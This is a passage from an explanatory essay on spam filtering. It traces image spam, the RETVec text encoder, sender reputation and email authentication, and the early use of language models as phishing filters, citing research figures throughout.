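Reading the text in images cut missed spam by about half in most cases. At the strictest limit, the filter did best when it ignored the text of the message, probably because that text was often word salad. The results hardly changed when the researchers had the image text typed out by hand, so the software's reading mistakes mattered little.

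The experiment was small, with 63 to 297 image messages in each test. The legitimate mail came from Enron and contained no images, so Fumera and colleagues could not measure how often the method would block a legitimate message with a picture, such as a scanned invoice.

They also wrote that spammers were not yet distorting the text in their images, and that such distortion was not an immediate concern. Their paper came out in December 2006, and by the end of that year Kaspersky was reporting images so distorted that recipients had trouble reading them. Spammers had also introduced animated images in August. Some showed the advertisement for up to ten minutes between flashes of meaningless shapes too brief to notice. By October, others put only a line or two of text in each frame, so that the whole message appeared only when the frames were overlaid. A text-recognition program that examined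 one frame at a time would never find the whole message.

The following year, the Cagliari group tested its own idea against distortion in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2007). They used an add-on for SpamAssassin that reads the text in an image and adds three points if it finds a listed word such as "stock". They replaced the pictures in 1,779 spam messages with one of their own, which they distorted in three ways that spammers used. People could read the picture even at the highest level of distortion.

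| Distortion at the highest level | Images the add-on recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Speckled text on a striped background | 0% |
| Letters shifted up and down over coloured shapes | about 66% |
| Thin lines in the background colour cut through the letters | 0% |

Yet SpamAssassin as a whole caught between 75% and 90% of the messages, because other rules matched. The researchers also ran it on about 2,000 messages with their original images. It caught 80.8% without text recognition and 86.8% with it. The text recognition add-on recognised a quarter of the messages as spam, but SpamAssassin would have caught most of those anyway.

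This result weakens the claim that reading the images was the remedy. Text recognition caught six more messages in every hundred, on top of the eighty caught by the existing rules, blocklists and word statistics. When the researchers switched off the word statistics and the blocklists, text recognition made a larger difference, raising the catch from 31.6% to 41.3%, but most of the image spam still reached the inbox. A better text reader would have caught more than this one, which only looked for exact keywords. Biggio and colleagues measured how much spam the filter caught but not how often it flagged legitimate mail.

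Text recognition was also slow. Virus Bulletin's *High-speed image part recognition* calls computing power the most pressing problem with image spam and reports that many network administrators restricted their users' ability to receive images.

Image classifiers were a faster alternative. They ignored what the text said and checked for general signs of spam. Kaspersky lists a large amount of text, few colours and an unusual choice of colours. One classifier tested in 2008 caught 90% of spam images and misclassified 0.86% of legitimate ones, and another was about 98% accurate.

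COMDOM Software objected in *High Speed Image Part Recognition* (2007) that some fast classifiers learned about an image's "envelope", such as its file format, and nothing about its content. A spammer can change the file format without changing the advertisement. Biggio and colleagues preferred to look for the distortion itself. Text that someone has deliberately made hard to read is suspicious whatever it says, just as a letter written as a character code is.

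### Why image spam declined

Symantec tracked image spam as a share of all spam. The figures below come from Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007), except May's, which comes from eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust*.

| Month in 2007 | Image spam as a share of all spam |
|---|---|
| January | 52% |
| March | 37% |
| April | 27% |
| May | 16% |
| June | 14.5% |

Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2008) reported that fewer than 8% of spam messages carried any attachment by January 2008. Image spam fell in the first half of 2007 while total spam stayed at about the same level, so spammers were sending fewer images.

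*Spammers Go Old School as Gimmicks Fail* reports that Symantec's Doug Bowers thought spammers "gave up" on images "as filters got better". Bowers's company sold filters, but his explanation fits the timing. That doesn't show that better perception was responsible, though. Analysts such as Zink were also blocking image spam with hand-written rules, and the SpamAssassin experiment suggests that most image spam had other features that identified it as spam.

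Two other drawbacks probably contributed to the decline of image spam. Most image messages were between 10 and 50 kilobytes, while most spam in the winter after the decline was between 2 and 5, so a botnet with a fixed amount of bandwidth could send several text messages for each image message. And the more a spammer distorted the picture, the fewer people could read it. Kaspersky had called distorted images a dead end at the end of 2006, which was premature because image spam had not yet peaked, but image spam did decline afterward.

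Some spammers moved their pictures into PDF files, which filters did not open. One such mailing went to more than 30 million people in eleven days in June 2007. Another kind of PDF spam looked like a professional stock newsletter, with none of the noise that image classifiers had learned to look for. eWeek reports that PDF spam peaked at nearly 20% of all spam but had fallen below 1% by the end of August. Image spam returned briefly at the end of 2011, when it made up about 8% of spam.

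### An encoder for disguised words

The best recent evidence for better perception comes from Gmail. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that converts words into numbers for a neural network to classify. Gmail's classifier had previously used SentencePiece, which cuts text into fragments from a fixed list. A misspelling or a Cyrillic letter can change the fragments completely, leaving the classifier little to connect the disguised word with the ordinary one.

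RETVec has no list of words or fragments. It handles each word in two steps.

1. It takes up to 16 characters and writes the number of each character as 24 binary digits, which gives 384 zeros and ones.
2. A small neural network with about 230,000 adjustable weights turns these into 256 numbers that represent the word.

The developers trained the network on words from 157 languages. They made 20 versions of each word, 16 with deliberate errors, and trained the network to give similar numbers to versions of the same word and different numbers to different words. The 22 kinds of error included missing letters, swapped adjacent letters, look-alike characters, stray punctuation and an emoji at the end. "Free" with a Cyrillic "е" should then get nearly the same numbers as plain "free", so the classifier can apply what it has learned about the ordinary spelling.

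On a collection of news articles, models using RETVec sorted 92.6% into the right category, and those using SentencePiece sorted 91.8%. When the researchers put an error into every word, accuracy fell to 81.2% with RETVec and 51.5% with SentencePiece.

Google (2023) announced that RETVec had improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% and reduced false positives by 19.4%. The first figure refers to spam that the old model would have missed. In a test that Bursztein and colleagues describe, the new model caught 38% of this spam, which raised the total share caught by about 0.51 percentage points. The old model must therefore have missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%.

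That is still a large improvement for users, who notice only the spam that gets through. The comparison also isolated the encoder's effect, since the researchers changed nothing else in the model. They set both models to treat 0.80% of legitimate mail as spam, so the 19.4% drop in false positives must come from a different measurement. All these figures come from Google's private data.

Google reports that RETVec also cut the classifier's time on the company's specialised chips by 83%, whereas text recognition in 2006 had needed too much computation for many mail servers. RETVec does not encode what words mean, and it would give a sensible set of numbers even to a string of random characters. This is strong evidence for the argument about perception, because a tiny component with no capacity for reasoning removed more than a third of the remaining errors.

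### Hidden text and QR codes

Some spammers do the opposite and add text that the filter reads but the person doesn't see. Kaspersky was already listing hidden HTML text among spammers' usual methods in 2006, and it was still in use in 2025. The sender adds innocent words to the message and uses its styling instructions to hide them, for instance by setting the font size to zero or matching the text colour to the background. This is a good word attack without the usual drawback of showing the recipient a paragraph of nonsense under the advertisement. Spammers can also use hidden letters to split a word, as they did with HTML comments in 2003.

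A filter can discard text that the styling makes invisible. It can't treat all hidden text as a sign of spam, because many legitimate newsletters use a hidden line to control the inbox preview. Invisibility also has no sharp limit, since very pale grey letters on white are technically visible but few people would notice them.

A newer form of image spam replaces the link with a QR code that the recipient scans with a phone. A filter that searches the text for web addresses finds none, and the page opens on the phone, which an employer's security software may not cover.

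A QR code should be easier for a filter to read than the distorted advertisements of 2006, which worked because people could read damaged text better than software could. A spammer can't distort a QR code too much, because the victim's phone has to read it to open the page. He can still hide it from a filter that examines one image file at a time by cutting the code into two images that appear side by side. He can also build the pattern from coloured table cells or block-shaped characters, which leaves no image file to examine. A filter would have to draw the whole email and look for the code in the result.

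### Was each gain limited to known tricks?

Critics of this approach can point out that nearly every improvement countered a trick somebody had already noticed. Fingerprints stopped identical images but failed when spammers varied them. Text recognition worked until spammers distorted the text. Detectors for images inside messages missed images inside PDFs. Even RETVec learned from 22 kinds of error that people had listed in advance, and it doesn't help with pictures or QR codes.

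The RETVec researchers' own tests give this objection some support. The researchers ran three published attacks that change characters in a text until a classifier gets it wrong. On average, the attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time against a model with RETVec, compared with 71.3% for one with SentencePiece. Against the RETVec model, one attack succeeded 67.9% of the time and another 9.7%. The test texts were news articles, and testing each change against Gmail would be slower, but a spammer with a Gmail account can still do it.

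The objection is weaker against a filter that displays the message as a mail program would and then reads the resulting image. Such a filter doesn't need separate detectors for comments, table cells, hidden text and sliced images, because it reads only what appears on the screen. Language models that can read images make this more practical than it was in 2006. Spammers would then have to exploit differences between machine and human vision, and image spammers found that doing so quickly lost them readers.

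Even this filter would not always see what the recipient sees, because mail programs don't all display a message the same way. If the message links to an image on the web, the sender can also show the filter a harmless picture and replace it before the recipient opens the message.

A spammer can also stop hiding text from the filter. The hive inspection email in the first section has no odd spellings, invisible text or pictures. The filter read every word of it correctly and still gave it a spam probability of .2.

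## The case for judging the sender instead of the message

The spammer behind the hive inspection email had registered its domain the day before and was sending the mail from other people's computers. Either fact could have made a provider suspicious without a look at the text, which had nothing wrong with it. A spammer can reword a message for free, but he needs machines to send it from, a domain for the link and perhaps accounts at an email provider, and these all take money or effort to replace. New wording won't help him if a provider can make them worthless soon after he starts sending.

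### Blocklists and lists of home connections

A blocklist is a shared list of internet addresses that have sent spam. When a machine connects to deliver mail, the receiving server looks up the machine's address and can refuse the connection before the message arrives. This takes far less computing than analysing the text. Hearn thinks blocklists worked better than patterns because they involved "burning something that the spammer had to pay money to obtain".

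Blocklists also gave their operators power over other people's mail, which led to bitter disputes. Many companies that sent mail in bulk did not think they were spamming, and nobody had a definition of spam that could settle the matter. In a mailing list post, *IronPort Blacklists Google*, McNett (2006) discussed a blocklist that had listed Google, and suspected that someone had maliciously reported Gmail addresses. Mistakes could be slow to correct, and another member of the list complained that a small site was still blocked long after she had filled in the operator's form. Some operators listed whole ranges of addresses, and Menahem and Puzis (2012), in *Detecting Spammers via Aggregated Historical Data Set*, point out that this can block legitimate senders who share a range with a spammer.

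Spammers evaded blocklists with botnets, because a newly hijacked computer has no record of sending spam. *Detecting Spammers with SNARE* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2009) cites earlier measurements in which about 10% of the IP addresses sending spam on any given day were new. Up to 20% of the spam that reached spam traps came from machines that weren't on any blocklist.

Spam fighters responded by listing the ranges of addresses that internet providers assign to home connections. Home users normally send their mail through a provider's server, so a home computer that tries to deliver mail directly is probably part of a botnet. A receiving server can refuse mail from the whole range before any computer in it sends spam. This also blocks mail from the few people who run their own mail server at home.

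This defence has lasted well, because a spammer can't escape it by changing his message or his software. Hearn writes that botnets sent enormous amounts of spam, but that it was the easiest kind to filter and took up very little of his time at Gmail. Menahem and Puzis expected the defence to weaken as the internet moved to IPv6, a newer and much larger system of addresses in which home connections need not be grouped in neat ranges.

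### How Gmail scored senders

A blocklist records only whether a sender is blocked. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how Gmail instead gave each sending domain a reputation score from 0 to 100 for how much of its mail was legitimate. A score of 70 meant that Gmail considered about 30% of the domain's mail spam. Gmail scored domains rather than IP addresses because domains are harder to obtain and change less often.

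According to Metro (2007), in *Gmail's spam filtering*, Gmail treated mail from domains that scored below a low threshold, perhaps 5, as spam, and mail from domains that scored above a high one, perhaps 80, as legitimate. Only mail from the domains in between went to a statistical filter. Few domains were in between. Taylor, quoted by Gmail's creator (Buchheit (2007), in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*), reports that spammers' domains clustered around 0 and most others between 90 and 100. The auction site eBay scored 98.2, so its mail skipped the statistical filter.

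The score combines two kinds of evidence. One is the filter's own verdicts on the domain's earlier mail, and the other is what users do with the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Hearn says that users' reports carried much more weight, and that the score was a moving average, so that recent mail gradually replaced old mail. Gmail's exact weights are secret, but a simplified formula shows why reports have to count for more:

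score = 100 × (g + w × n) / (g + b + w × (n + r))

Here g and b are the numbers of messages the filter classified as good and bad, n and r are the numbers of "Not Spam" and "Report Spam" clicks, and w is the weight of one click.

Suppose Gmail has delivered the first 10,000 copies of the hive message. The filter classified every copy as legitimate, so the spammer's domain has a perfect score of 100 based on automatic classifications alone. Then 300 recipients report the message as spam.

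| Weight of one report | Score of the domain | What happens to the next copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | Goes to the inbox |
| 100 | 25 | Goes to the statistical filter |
| 1,000 | 3 | Goes to the spam folder |

Even in the middle row, the statistical filter gives the message a spam probability of 0.2 and delivers it. To stop this mailing, the provider has to trust 300 people over 10,000 classifications by its own software.

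Letting users define spam also ended the arguments with bulk mailers, and Hearn adds that this definition covered anything spammers might invent. The definition works less well for mail that some people want and others don't, such as a shop's weekly offers. Gmail partly dealt with this by letting each user's choices about a sender override the general score.

Taylor thought that a score of 0 was trustworthy, because users who disagreed would rescue the mail from their spam folders and the score would rise. But a year later, in *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen (2007) conceded that many users rarely check those folders. When no one rescues a sender's mail, that is therefore only weak evidence that the sender deserved to be blocked. New spam posed a similar problem. If fewer than half of the recipients report it, and the provider treats every unreported message as legitimate,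 most copies enter the training data mislabeled.

Virus Bulletin's *Gmail slashes spam FPs* (2006) provides some outside evidence on false positives. It covers a survey by Lyris, an email marketing firm, which subscribed to large numbers of legitimate newsletters and counted how many failed to reach the inbox. Gmail wrongly filtered 2.97% of them, down from 44% in the previous quarter, while Hotmail wrongly filtered 18.2%. The survey doesn't show what Gmail had changed, and newsletters are harder to judge than personal mail. Still, such a large drop in three months suggests that at least one of Gmail's methods had been working badly.

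### Scores that spread

Gmail's engineers later extended the method from domains to other features of a message, such as the domains in its links. They also let scores spread, so if a message from an unknown internet address contains a link with a bad score, the address and the other links that arrive from it get bad scores too.

A spammer who wants a fresh start therefore has to change everything at once. Suppose a filter scores 20 features and he has a 95% chance of changing each one. He will change all 20 only 36% of the time, and otherwise any feature he missed will connect his new domains and machines to the old ones. Hearn thinks this was especially hard on spammers who rented botnets, because they had little control over the details of the sending machines. The need to change every feature also explains why Gmail kept most of them secret.

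The basic design lasted. In *A Zero Spam Mail System* (2019), a discussion among email engineers, Google's Brandon Long said Taylor would still recognise the system. It had become larger and faster, and it kept scores for many more features, with machine learning added "for some edge cases". Long also warned that if spam seemed like a solved problem, that was "only due to dedicated work", though the staff needed grew much more slowly than the number of users.

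### The fight over links and accounts

Links became the main battleground because nearly every spammer needs one that works. Hearn describes the fight as a series of moves.

1. Spammers used plain links, and filters blocked any message that contained a known bad one.
2. Spammers broke up the links and asked readers to put them back together. Many readers couldn't or wouldn't, and profits fell.
3. Spammers bought random domain names in bulk, choosing endings that were cheap or free. The reputation of whole endings, such as .cc, collapsed.
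4. The companies that sell domains cracked down, so spammers put their pages on free blogging sites and hid their links behind link shorteners, which also had many honest users.
5. Large hosting sites connected their spam filters to their hosting, so that a page disappeared automatically once its link got a bad score. The first versions were too slow, and Hearn built a faster one for Google.

Spammers also broke into ordinary websites, but most of these sites appeared too rarely in legitimate mail to have a strong reputation. Spammers found ways around almost every defense, but these lost them readers or took money or work. By contrast, sending a new list of words in a word salad took almost no money or work.

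Spammers also needed to send from machines with good reputations, and the best belonged to the webmail companies. A receiving server could hardly block Gmail, and Gmail left the user's IP address out of its messages, so nobody outside Google could tell which ones came from a spammer's computer. Google began letting anyone open an account in about 2006, and from then until 2010 much of its anti-spam work went into filtering sign-ups.

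Google already required new users to read distorted letters in a picture, a test called a CAPTCHA, to keep out automatic programs. Taylor and colleagues found that spammers passed the pictures on to people, some of whom were paid while others solved them unknowingly when trying to reach another website. Hearn wrote a system that detected automated sign-ups by sending a different encrypted program to each visitor's browser, and by his account it eliminated the scripts it targeted.

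Black-market prices give a rough measure of how well this worked. When Hearn's team started, 1,000 Gmail accounts cost about $25. By 2014 they cost about $100, while 1,000 Hotmail accounts cost $10. The cheapest botnet on the spammers' forum charged $100 per million messages. To match that rate, a spammer had to send 250 messages from each Gmail account at the older price and 1,000 at the newer one, while Google tried to close the account before he got that far. But Gmail messages were worth more than a botnet's because they were much more likely to reach an inbox.

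The price of accounts could not go much above $100 per 1,000. Large websites let suspected spammers verify themselves with a code sent to a phone, because otherwise they would shut out real people. At around that price, it became profitable to buy SIM cards in bulk and use up their phone numbers on verification.

### Why speed mattered

A sender's score is useful only if it falls before the mailing ends. Singaraju and Kang (2007), in *RepuScore*, proposed a system in which organisations would pool their scores, and published a formula that makes the problem easy to see:

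new score = α × previous score + (1 − α) × share of good mail in the latest period

The weight α determines how much the past counts. Suppose a spammer breaks into the mail server of a garden centre whose domain has a score of 96. Every day he sends 50,000 spam messages alongside the garden centre's usual 2,000 legitimate ones, so only 3.8% of the domain's mail is good. Assume the provider correctly identifies all the spam by the end of each day.

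| α | Score after one day | Days until the score is below 5 |
|---|---|---|
| .1 | 13 | 2 |
| .5 | 50 | 7 |
| .9 | 87 | 42 |

With α at .9, the domain still has a score above 80 after the first day, and its spam still reaches the inbox. A low α fixes this but makes scores swing more sharply, so an honest company could lose its good reputation over one unpopular newsletter. Updating more often is a better solution. With α at .5 and the same mix of mail, hourly updates would bring the score below 5 in seven hours instead of seven days.

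The first version of Gmail's system for scoring senders calculated scores in large batches and took hours to catch up. Spammers tried to finish sending before the scores were updated, and Taylor and colleagues saw the sources and contents of some phishing campaigns change from hour to hour. Google eventually replaced the batches with a system that recalculated scores continuously across data centres around the world. Hearn considered even a three-minute delay too long. In that time, 1,000 hijacked computers working at the Storm botnet's rate could send 456,000 messages.

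Providers can save time by acting on fewer reports. *Trusting Spam Reporters* proposes giving each user a reputation too, based on the accuracy of their earlier reports, so that a few reliable users can stop a mailing that would otherwise take many complaints to stop. The security company Cloudmark used the same idea. According to its *White Papers*, its service aimed to judge a message from the first few reports and filtered mail for about 180 million people.

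### Checking the name on the message

A domain's reputation is useful only if spammers can't forge the domain. The protocol that carries email, which dates from 1982, has no built-in check on the sender's name, so anyone could put a bank's address on a message. Three later standards, together called authentication, add this check.

1. Under SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the machines that may send mail for it. The receiving server checks whether the machine that connected is on the list.
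2. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature made with a secret key. The receiving server checks the signature against a public key that the domain's owner has published.
3. Under DMARC, the domain that passed one of these checks must also match the one in the "From" line that the reader sees. The owner can ask receivers to deliver messages that fail, put them in the spam folder or reject them.

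DMARC is necessary because SPF alone checks a return address that most people never look at. A spammer could pass SPF by using his own domain there and still put a bank's address in the "From" line.

SPF also fails when someone forwards a message, because the forwarding machine isn't on the original sender's list. Microsoft's *Response to trust based messages* explains that DKIM avoids this by attaching the sender's identity to the content, so the message's route doesn't matter. But a mailing list that adds a footer changes the content and can break the DKIM signature.

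Domain owners make mistakes with these records. *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023) describes several Australian organisations whose SPF lists included a range of addresses at Amazon's cloud service, so anyone could rent a server in that range and send mail in their names. Receivers don't always enforce the results either. In tests in *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), between 3% and 61% of forged messages reached the inbox at providers that checked all three standards, and between 43% and 77% at those that checked only SPF and DKIM.

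Authentication shows which domain sent a message, but not whether the domain's owner is honest. The hive spammer owns hive-visits.example, so he can list his rented machines, sign every copy and pass all three checks. Wong (2005), who led the council promoting SPF, expected this. His guide to the new standards has a chapter for spammers, and in its headings he tells them to publish SPF records, buy their own domains and reuse expired ones.

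Singaraju and Kang note that spammers were among the first to adopt authentication. It took little work to set up, and some receivers were likely to trust authenticated mail more. Metro gives Gmail's figures from 2006, which include domains that Gmail matched to machines by guesswork. About 74% of legitimate messages and about 40% of spam passed authentication. If four out of five messages were spam, as in other estimates from that period, about two-thirds of the authenticated mail was spam.

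When a spammer authenticates his mail, receivers can more easily blame his domain for it. In *IETF Policy on dogfood consumption or avoidance* (2019), one engineer remarked that much of his spam folder had passed DMARC, and another replied that the filter could have put those messages there because of the domains' reputation alone. Wong had likewise argued in 2005 that authentication is worth little until receivers combine it with a record of each sender's behavior.

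### Recognising a spammer from the first packet

A sender with no record has no reputation to judge. Hao and colleagues tried to solve this by judging how a machine sends mail, without reading the mail. Their logs came from a reputation service run by the security company McAfee and covered about 25 million messages a day in late October and early November 2007.

Some of the clues were available as soon as a machine tried to connect. One was distance, since 90% of legitimate mail travels no further than about 2,500 miles, compared with 28% of spam. Spamming machines also often have many other senders at neighbouring addresses, because botnets infect whole networks. They send steadily until about nine in the evening, when people start to switch their computers off, while legitimate mail follows office hours. The most useful clue was which company's network the machine belonged to. Twenty networks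 contained 42% of the spamming addresses.

Hao and colleagues trained a classifier on three days of data at a time and tested it on the next day's data. They set it to catch 70% of spam, about as much as blocklists caught, and measured how much legitimate mail it wrongly flagged.

| Information used | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|
| The sender's network only | 0.76% |
| Everything available from the first packet | 0.44% |
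| The above, plus the message's length and number of recipients | 0.29% |
| The above, plus 24 hours of the sender's history | 0.20% |
| All of these, for addresses absent from the training data | 5.2% |

At the rates in the second row, a server that receives a million messages, 95% of them spam as in these logs, could turn away 665,000 spam messages unread, along with 220 legitimate ones. That is too many legitimate messages to throw away, and Hao and colleagues suggested using the system to decide which messages to examine more closely. They also thought daily retraining would be enough to keep it accurate.

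The last row matters most for the gap in reputation, and it is much worse. More than one in twenty legitimate messages from unfamiliar addresses were flagged. The test was also easier than real filtering because it used only messages that McAfee's system had marked as certainly spam or certainly legitimate.

A spammer could change most of these patterns, but doing so would make his botnet less useful. If each hijacked computer sent mail only to people nearby, he could not use the whole botnet to target one country. If his machines sent mail only during working hours, they would send less of it. Hao and colleagues expected more trouble from spam sent through webmail accounts, where the connecting machine belongs to a reputable company and also sends plenty of legitimate mail.

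Menahem and Puzis got a higher catch rate three years later with 9.5 million log entries from a large European internet provider. Their method summarised each machine's behaviour over several time periods. It caught more than 94% of the spam that had passed the provider's blocklist, with false positives below 0.5%. It could also have made content analysis unnecessary for about four in five messages. The method learned from labels produced by a commercial content filter, so these figures measure how well a sender's history predicts that filter's output. Spam that the filter missed counted as legitimate.

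### Rules for bulk senders

For about twenty years, authentication was mostly voluntary. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that they would require it from anyone sending them mail in bulk. Word to the Wise, a consultancy for companies that send email, lists the main conditions. Senders must authenticate their mail under the domain that readers see, publish a DMARC record and offer an easy way to unsubscribe. They must also keep complaints below 0.3%, or fewer than 15 people in a mailing of 5,000.

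The companies planned to start enforcing the rules in February 2024 but delayed part of the enforcement after firms that send mail for others explained how hard it would be to comply. Twilio, one such firm, says that Google requires DMARC from anyone sending it more than 5,000 messages a day, and that Gmail rejects mail whose "From" line doesn't match an authenticated domain. Google's Postmaster Tools dashboards show domain owners their spam rates and authentication results. In July 2025 Gmail was still telling some senders that their unsubscribe arrangements needed work. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules in 2025 for high-volume senders to its consumer mail service.

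It is hard to say how much spam these rules have stopped. They make it harder to forge someone else's domain, and they give legitimate companies a reason to stop mailing people who don't want to hear from them. But a drop in unauthenticated mail doesn't imply an equal drop in spam, because spammers can authenticate too. The hive spammer would meet every condition except the complaint limit, which he would exceed only after people had received his message. The rules probably help most by giving more senders a reliable name, which makes each name's reputation more informative.

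### Fake votes

Because reputation depends on users' reports, a spammer can open accounts and mark his own mail as "Not Spam". Hearn says this was "not a theoretical problem". In the example above, where each report has a weight of 1,000, six fake reports would be enough to raise the hive domain's score from 3 back to 5. The next copies would go to the statistical filter, which would deliver them.

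To keep this up for all two million copies, with people complaining at the same rate, the spammer would need about 1,160 accounts with one vote each. They would have cost $29 when Hearn's team began and $116 after the price rose. Making accounts more expensive helps, but not enough on its own. A provider also has to discount votes from new accounts and from people whose earlier votes were wrong, as *Trusting Spam Reporters* proposes. A spammer can still build up a good voting record first, but this takes time and he risks losing all the accounts at once.

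### Reading everyone's mail

To judge senders by reputation, a provider has to see legitimate mail as well as spam, because a sender's score can recover only if the provider knows about the messages people wanted. This conflicts with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message.

A recipient's own device could decrypt each message and report its features to a central service. Hearn objected that the service would then learn who people write to and which links they receive. It also couldn't check the reports, so spammers could submit favorable reports about mail that never existed, and companies could report their rivals as spammers. He thought spam would be very hard to fight under these conditions.

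Checks on accounts also reduce privacy. Many countries require identification to buy a SIM card, so a phone check can let a government identify an account's owner. Hearn adds that Edward Snowden's leaks showed American and British intelligence agencies tapping a security system that Hearn's team had designed for Gmail.

A method like that of Hao and colleagues avoids some of these problems, because it needs only the sender's address and the pattern of sending. But someone or something must first identify which past senders were spammers. McAfee's scores came partly from people and from programs that examined the mail in more depth. Gmail's scores also depend on people reading their messages and on a filter that analyses them. Judging senders reduces how often people or programs have to judge messages, but it can't replace that work entirely.

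### New senders and small ones

When a provider has no record of a sender, it has to let some mail through to find out what users think of it. Singaraju and Kang explain that a high starting score lets spammers keep buying new domains and using each one until its score drops, while a low starting score keeps a new business's mail from being delivered, so the business never has the chance to earn a better score.

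Small senders can stay in this position for years. Bjørn (2019) argued on a mailing list for network operators that Gmail might block them simply because too few of its users want their mail for that to show up in its data. He was replying to John Levine, who said that Google accepted his mail without trouble, including messages from his mailing list. Both can be right, since a filter may treat most small senders well and still have too little evidence to correct its mistakes about the rest.

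Small receivers may not need Gmail's scale. One participant in the 2019 discussion ran an experimental service for a few friends and relatives. He reported that by recognising good domains, it could deliver 90% of their legitimate mail without running it through SpamAssassin, which gave the filter a tenth as many chances to block a real message. This is his own account, and it covers a very small group whose mail probably came mostly from familiar domains.

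### Borrowed reputations

The more receivers rely on reputation, the more spammers gain by stealing a good one. Simpson, in *Sender Authentication, Gmail abuse, IPv6 … Discuss!*, calls this the "Achilles heel" of authentication and reputation systems. Menahem and Puzis give the example of a small firm that goes bankrupt and leaves behind an internet address with years of good behaviour. Spammers look for such addresses and can use them until their reputation scores fall.

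Spammers often don't have to break into anything. In January 2017 the blog Word to the Wise described companies that sent sales pitches to businesses through their customers' Google accounts. Each account sent only a modest amount, and the software that ran the campaign was on rented Amazon servers that left no trace of who was behind it. To the recipients' filters, the messages looked like ordinary mail from Google. Two months earlier, another writer on the blog had called such mail a short-term problem that better filtering would solve. The January writer doubted that Google or Amazon could do much about it at scale.

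Providers can watch for changes in an account's behavior, such as suddenly writing to thousands of strangers. That works against bulk spam, because a spammer who needs volume will eventually behave unlike the account's owner. It helps little when a criminal breaks into a supplier's mailbox and sends one message asking a customer's accountant to pay the next invoice into a different bank account. The message passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and it comes from a domain with an excellent score and from someone the accountant writes to every week. It contains no link, so the request is the only suspicious thing about it.

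## The case for general reasoning: language models as filters

A careful accountant might still question that request. He knows that suppliers seldom change banks and that criminals often pose as suppliers who have, so he would phone the supplier before paying. He can do this the first time he sees such a message, even if no one has reported it. The best argument for putting a large language model in a spam filter is that it could do something similar. The model learns to predict the next word from an enormous amount of text, and in doing so learns a good deal about how companies, public offices and frauds work.

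The other defences leave a gap before analysts, new labels or complaints catch up, and the senders of the hive inspection fraud make their money in that gap. A language model could flag the first copy from its meaning alone. It could also flag the chimney version or a Portuguese translation, because the purpose is the same. When a message is written to a single accountant, the meaning of the request may be the only evidence.

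The SpaLLM-Guard experiment gives this argument some support. Its language model recognised recent spam text messages far better than conventional classifiers did, although both were trained on the same set of older messages.

But no model can read facts that aren't in the message. Some suppliers really do change banks, and the accountant would check with a phone call, which a filter can't make.

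### How a language model reaches a verdict

The simplest method is prompting. A program adds a written instruction to the email and gives the combined text to the model, which computes a probability for every token that could come next. The instruction asks for one of two labels, so nearly all the probability should fall on those two. If the model assigns .6 to "phishing" and .2 to "safe", the program can use .6/(.6 + .2), or .75, as the message's score. The method requires no examples, and changing the filter's task means rewriting a sentence or two.

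Many tests ignore the score and use the label the model writes. Others ask the model to state its confidence, which works less well. In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026) tried this with three language models and found that the stated probabilities were off by 16 to 22 percentage points on average. This is a problem for an email provider, which needs a trustworthy score to set a threshold that rarely blocks legitimate mail.

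The other method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on labelled mail. The model turns the whole message into a list of numbers, h₁ to hₙ, and a final step combines them:

log odds of spam = w₀ + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

This is the formula for logistic regression, except that each h depends on the whole message rather than on whether one word is present. Training usually adjusts the model as well as the weights, so that "pay the booking fee" and "settle the reservation charge" produce similar numbers. RETVec did something similar for different spellings of a single word.

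Fine-tuned models do well on mail that resembles their training data. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), two small, old models, BERT and GPT-2, missed about 1% of the spam in the Enron collection and wrongly flagged 1% to 1.5% of the legitimate mail. The models' broad knowledge of language helps them generalise, but fine-tuning is still a form of retraining, and somebody has to label the mail. A full test of whether reasoning alone can recognise a new fraud requires prompting a model without any examples.

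### Judging mail and reviewing complaints

Google's custom models are of the second kind. According to OODA Loop (2024), Google first deployed them in late 2023 and trained them on "the latest, most terrible spam and phishing". The company valued them for finding messages similar in meaning to known spam. That should help them catch the chimney version of the hive fraud once somebody has identified the original.

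A year later, in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Wen (2024) credited one Gmail model with blocking 20% more spam than before and reviewing 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Wen, who managed the product, doesn't say what the 20% is a share of. It can hardly be all spam, because Gmail was already blocking nearly all of it. It probably refers to spam that used to get through, as the 38% figure for RETVec did.

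He also reports that users complained of 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. That drop reflects everything Google had added during the year, as well as how many scams criminals sent and how readily people reported them.

The figure for reviewing reports may matter more. A model that judges incoming mail has to handle billions of messages within seconds, and each mistake can keep a real message from reaching someone. Reviewing complaints involves only the messages people have already reported, so the model can take minutes, and a wrong label is just one bad example among many. Analysts and volunteers used to do this work, and there were never enough of them.

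Suppose, as in the reputation example, that 300 of the first 10,000 recipients report the hive message. A language model could read the 300 reports and separate complaints about fraud from complaints about a dull newsletter. The provider could use the results to retrain an ordinary filter or lower the domain's score. The language model wouldn't have to read the remaining 1,990,000 copies. Wen doesn't explain what Google does with its reviews, but this would be an obvious use for them.

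Just before Black Friday in 2024, Google added another model to supervise its existing defences. When those defences flag a risky message, the model evaluates hundreds of signals and chooses which protections to apply, so it too works on a small selection of mail. In March 2025, Microsoft also announced an agent to sort the suspicious messages that employees report to their company's security team.

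### Good at fraud, hard on ordinary mail

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested three leading models of that year without giving them any examples. They first used 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails. For a separate test of languages, they translated 170 legitimate and 9 phishing English messages into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi.

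| Model | Accuracy on the 2,000 emails | Legitimate mail flagged, English | Legitimate mail flagged, average of the translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 2.4% | 24.1% |
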